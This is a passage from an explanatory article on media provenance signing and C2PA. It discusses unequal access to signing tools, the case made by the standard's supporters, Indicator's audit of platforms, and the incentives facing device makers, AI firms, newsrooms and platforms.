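Access to signing is unequal. The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199 in the United States. At launch, Apple did not offer Reference Image in China, citing regulatory requirements, and buyers in the EU could view reference images but not capture them. A person filming police violence on a cheap phone will usually have no signed record, even if the video is genuine. If newsrooms and courts came to expect one, they would be more likely to doubt that person than a well-equipped broadcaster.

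The NSA's guidance advises against treating a missing provenance record as evidence that a file is fake. This protects witnesses whose footage is unsigned, but it also means a forger loses little by deleting a record. Wider access to signing and free tools such as ProofMode would ease this conflict, but neither would help with footage that people have already shot.

### The supporters' case and the incentives

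Members of C2PA say an open standard is slow to build because so many companies have to agree on it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* calls 2025 a turning point, when signing reached ordinary phone users through the Pixel 10 and professional video through Sony's camcorder. The initiative, which has more than 6,000 members, says AI laws sped up adoption but did not create the need for it. C2PA says thousands of organisations implement or contribute to the standard.

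The products that supporters list are real, and Indicator's second audit found progress on four of its five platforms. But supporters and critics can both be right, because most of the supporters' evidence is about the records companies create, while the critics' evidence is about what reaches viewers. Bruna Martins dos Santos of WITNESS told Indicator after the audit that the industry still needed a "sectoral approach", and David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, said the results showed that nobody could take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously.

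Incentives help explain the difference. A camera maker can sell signing as a feature even if the record disappears. An AI company can show regulators that it marks its output, whatever platforms do with the mark. A newsroom benefits only if the record reaches its audience or clients, which is partly why Reuters wants a watermark as a backup. IPTC reports that Angela Pacienza of *The Globe and Mail* told publishers at the Toronto summit, "Big tech is not going to help us."

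Platforms have to do much of the work of supporting provenance, while the benefit goes largely to the publishers whose videos they carry. They must rebuild the software that processes uploads, take responsibility for new signatures, and deal with creators who object to the labels on their videos. Large platforms will have a legal reason to do this work from January 2027, when California bans them from knowingly stripping provenance data where it is technically feasible to keep it.
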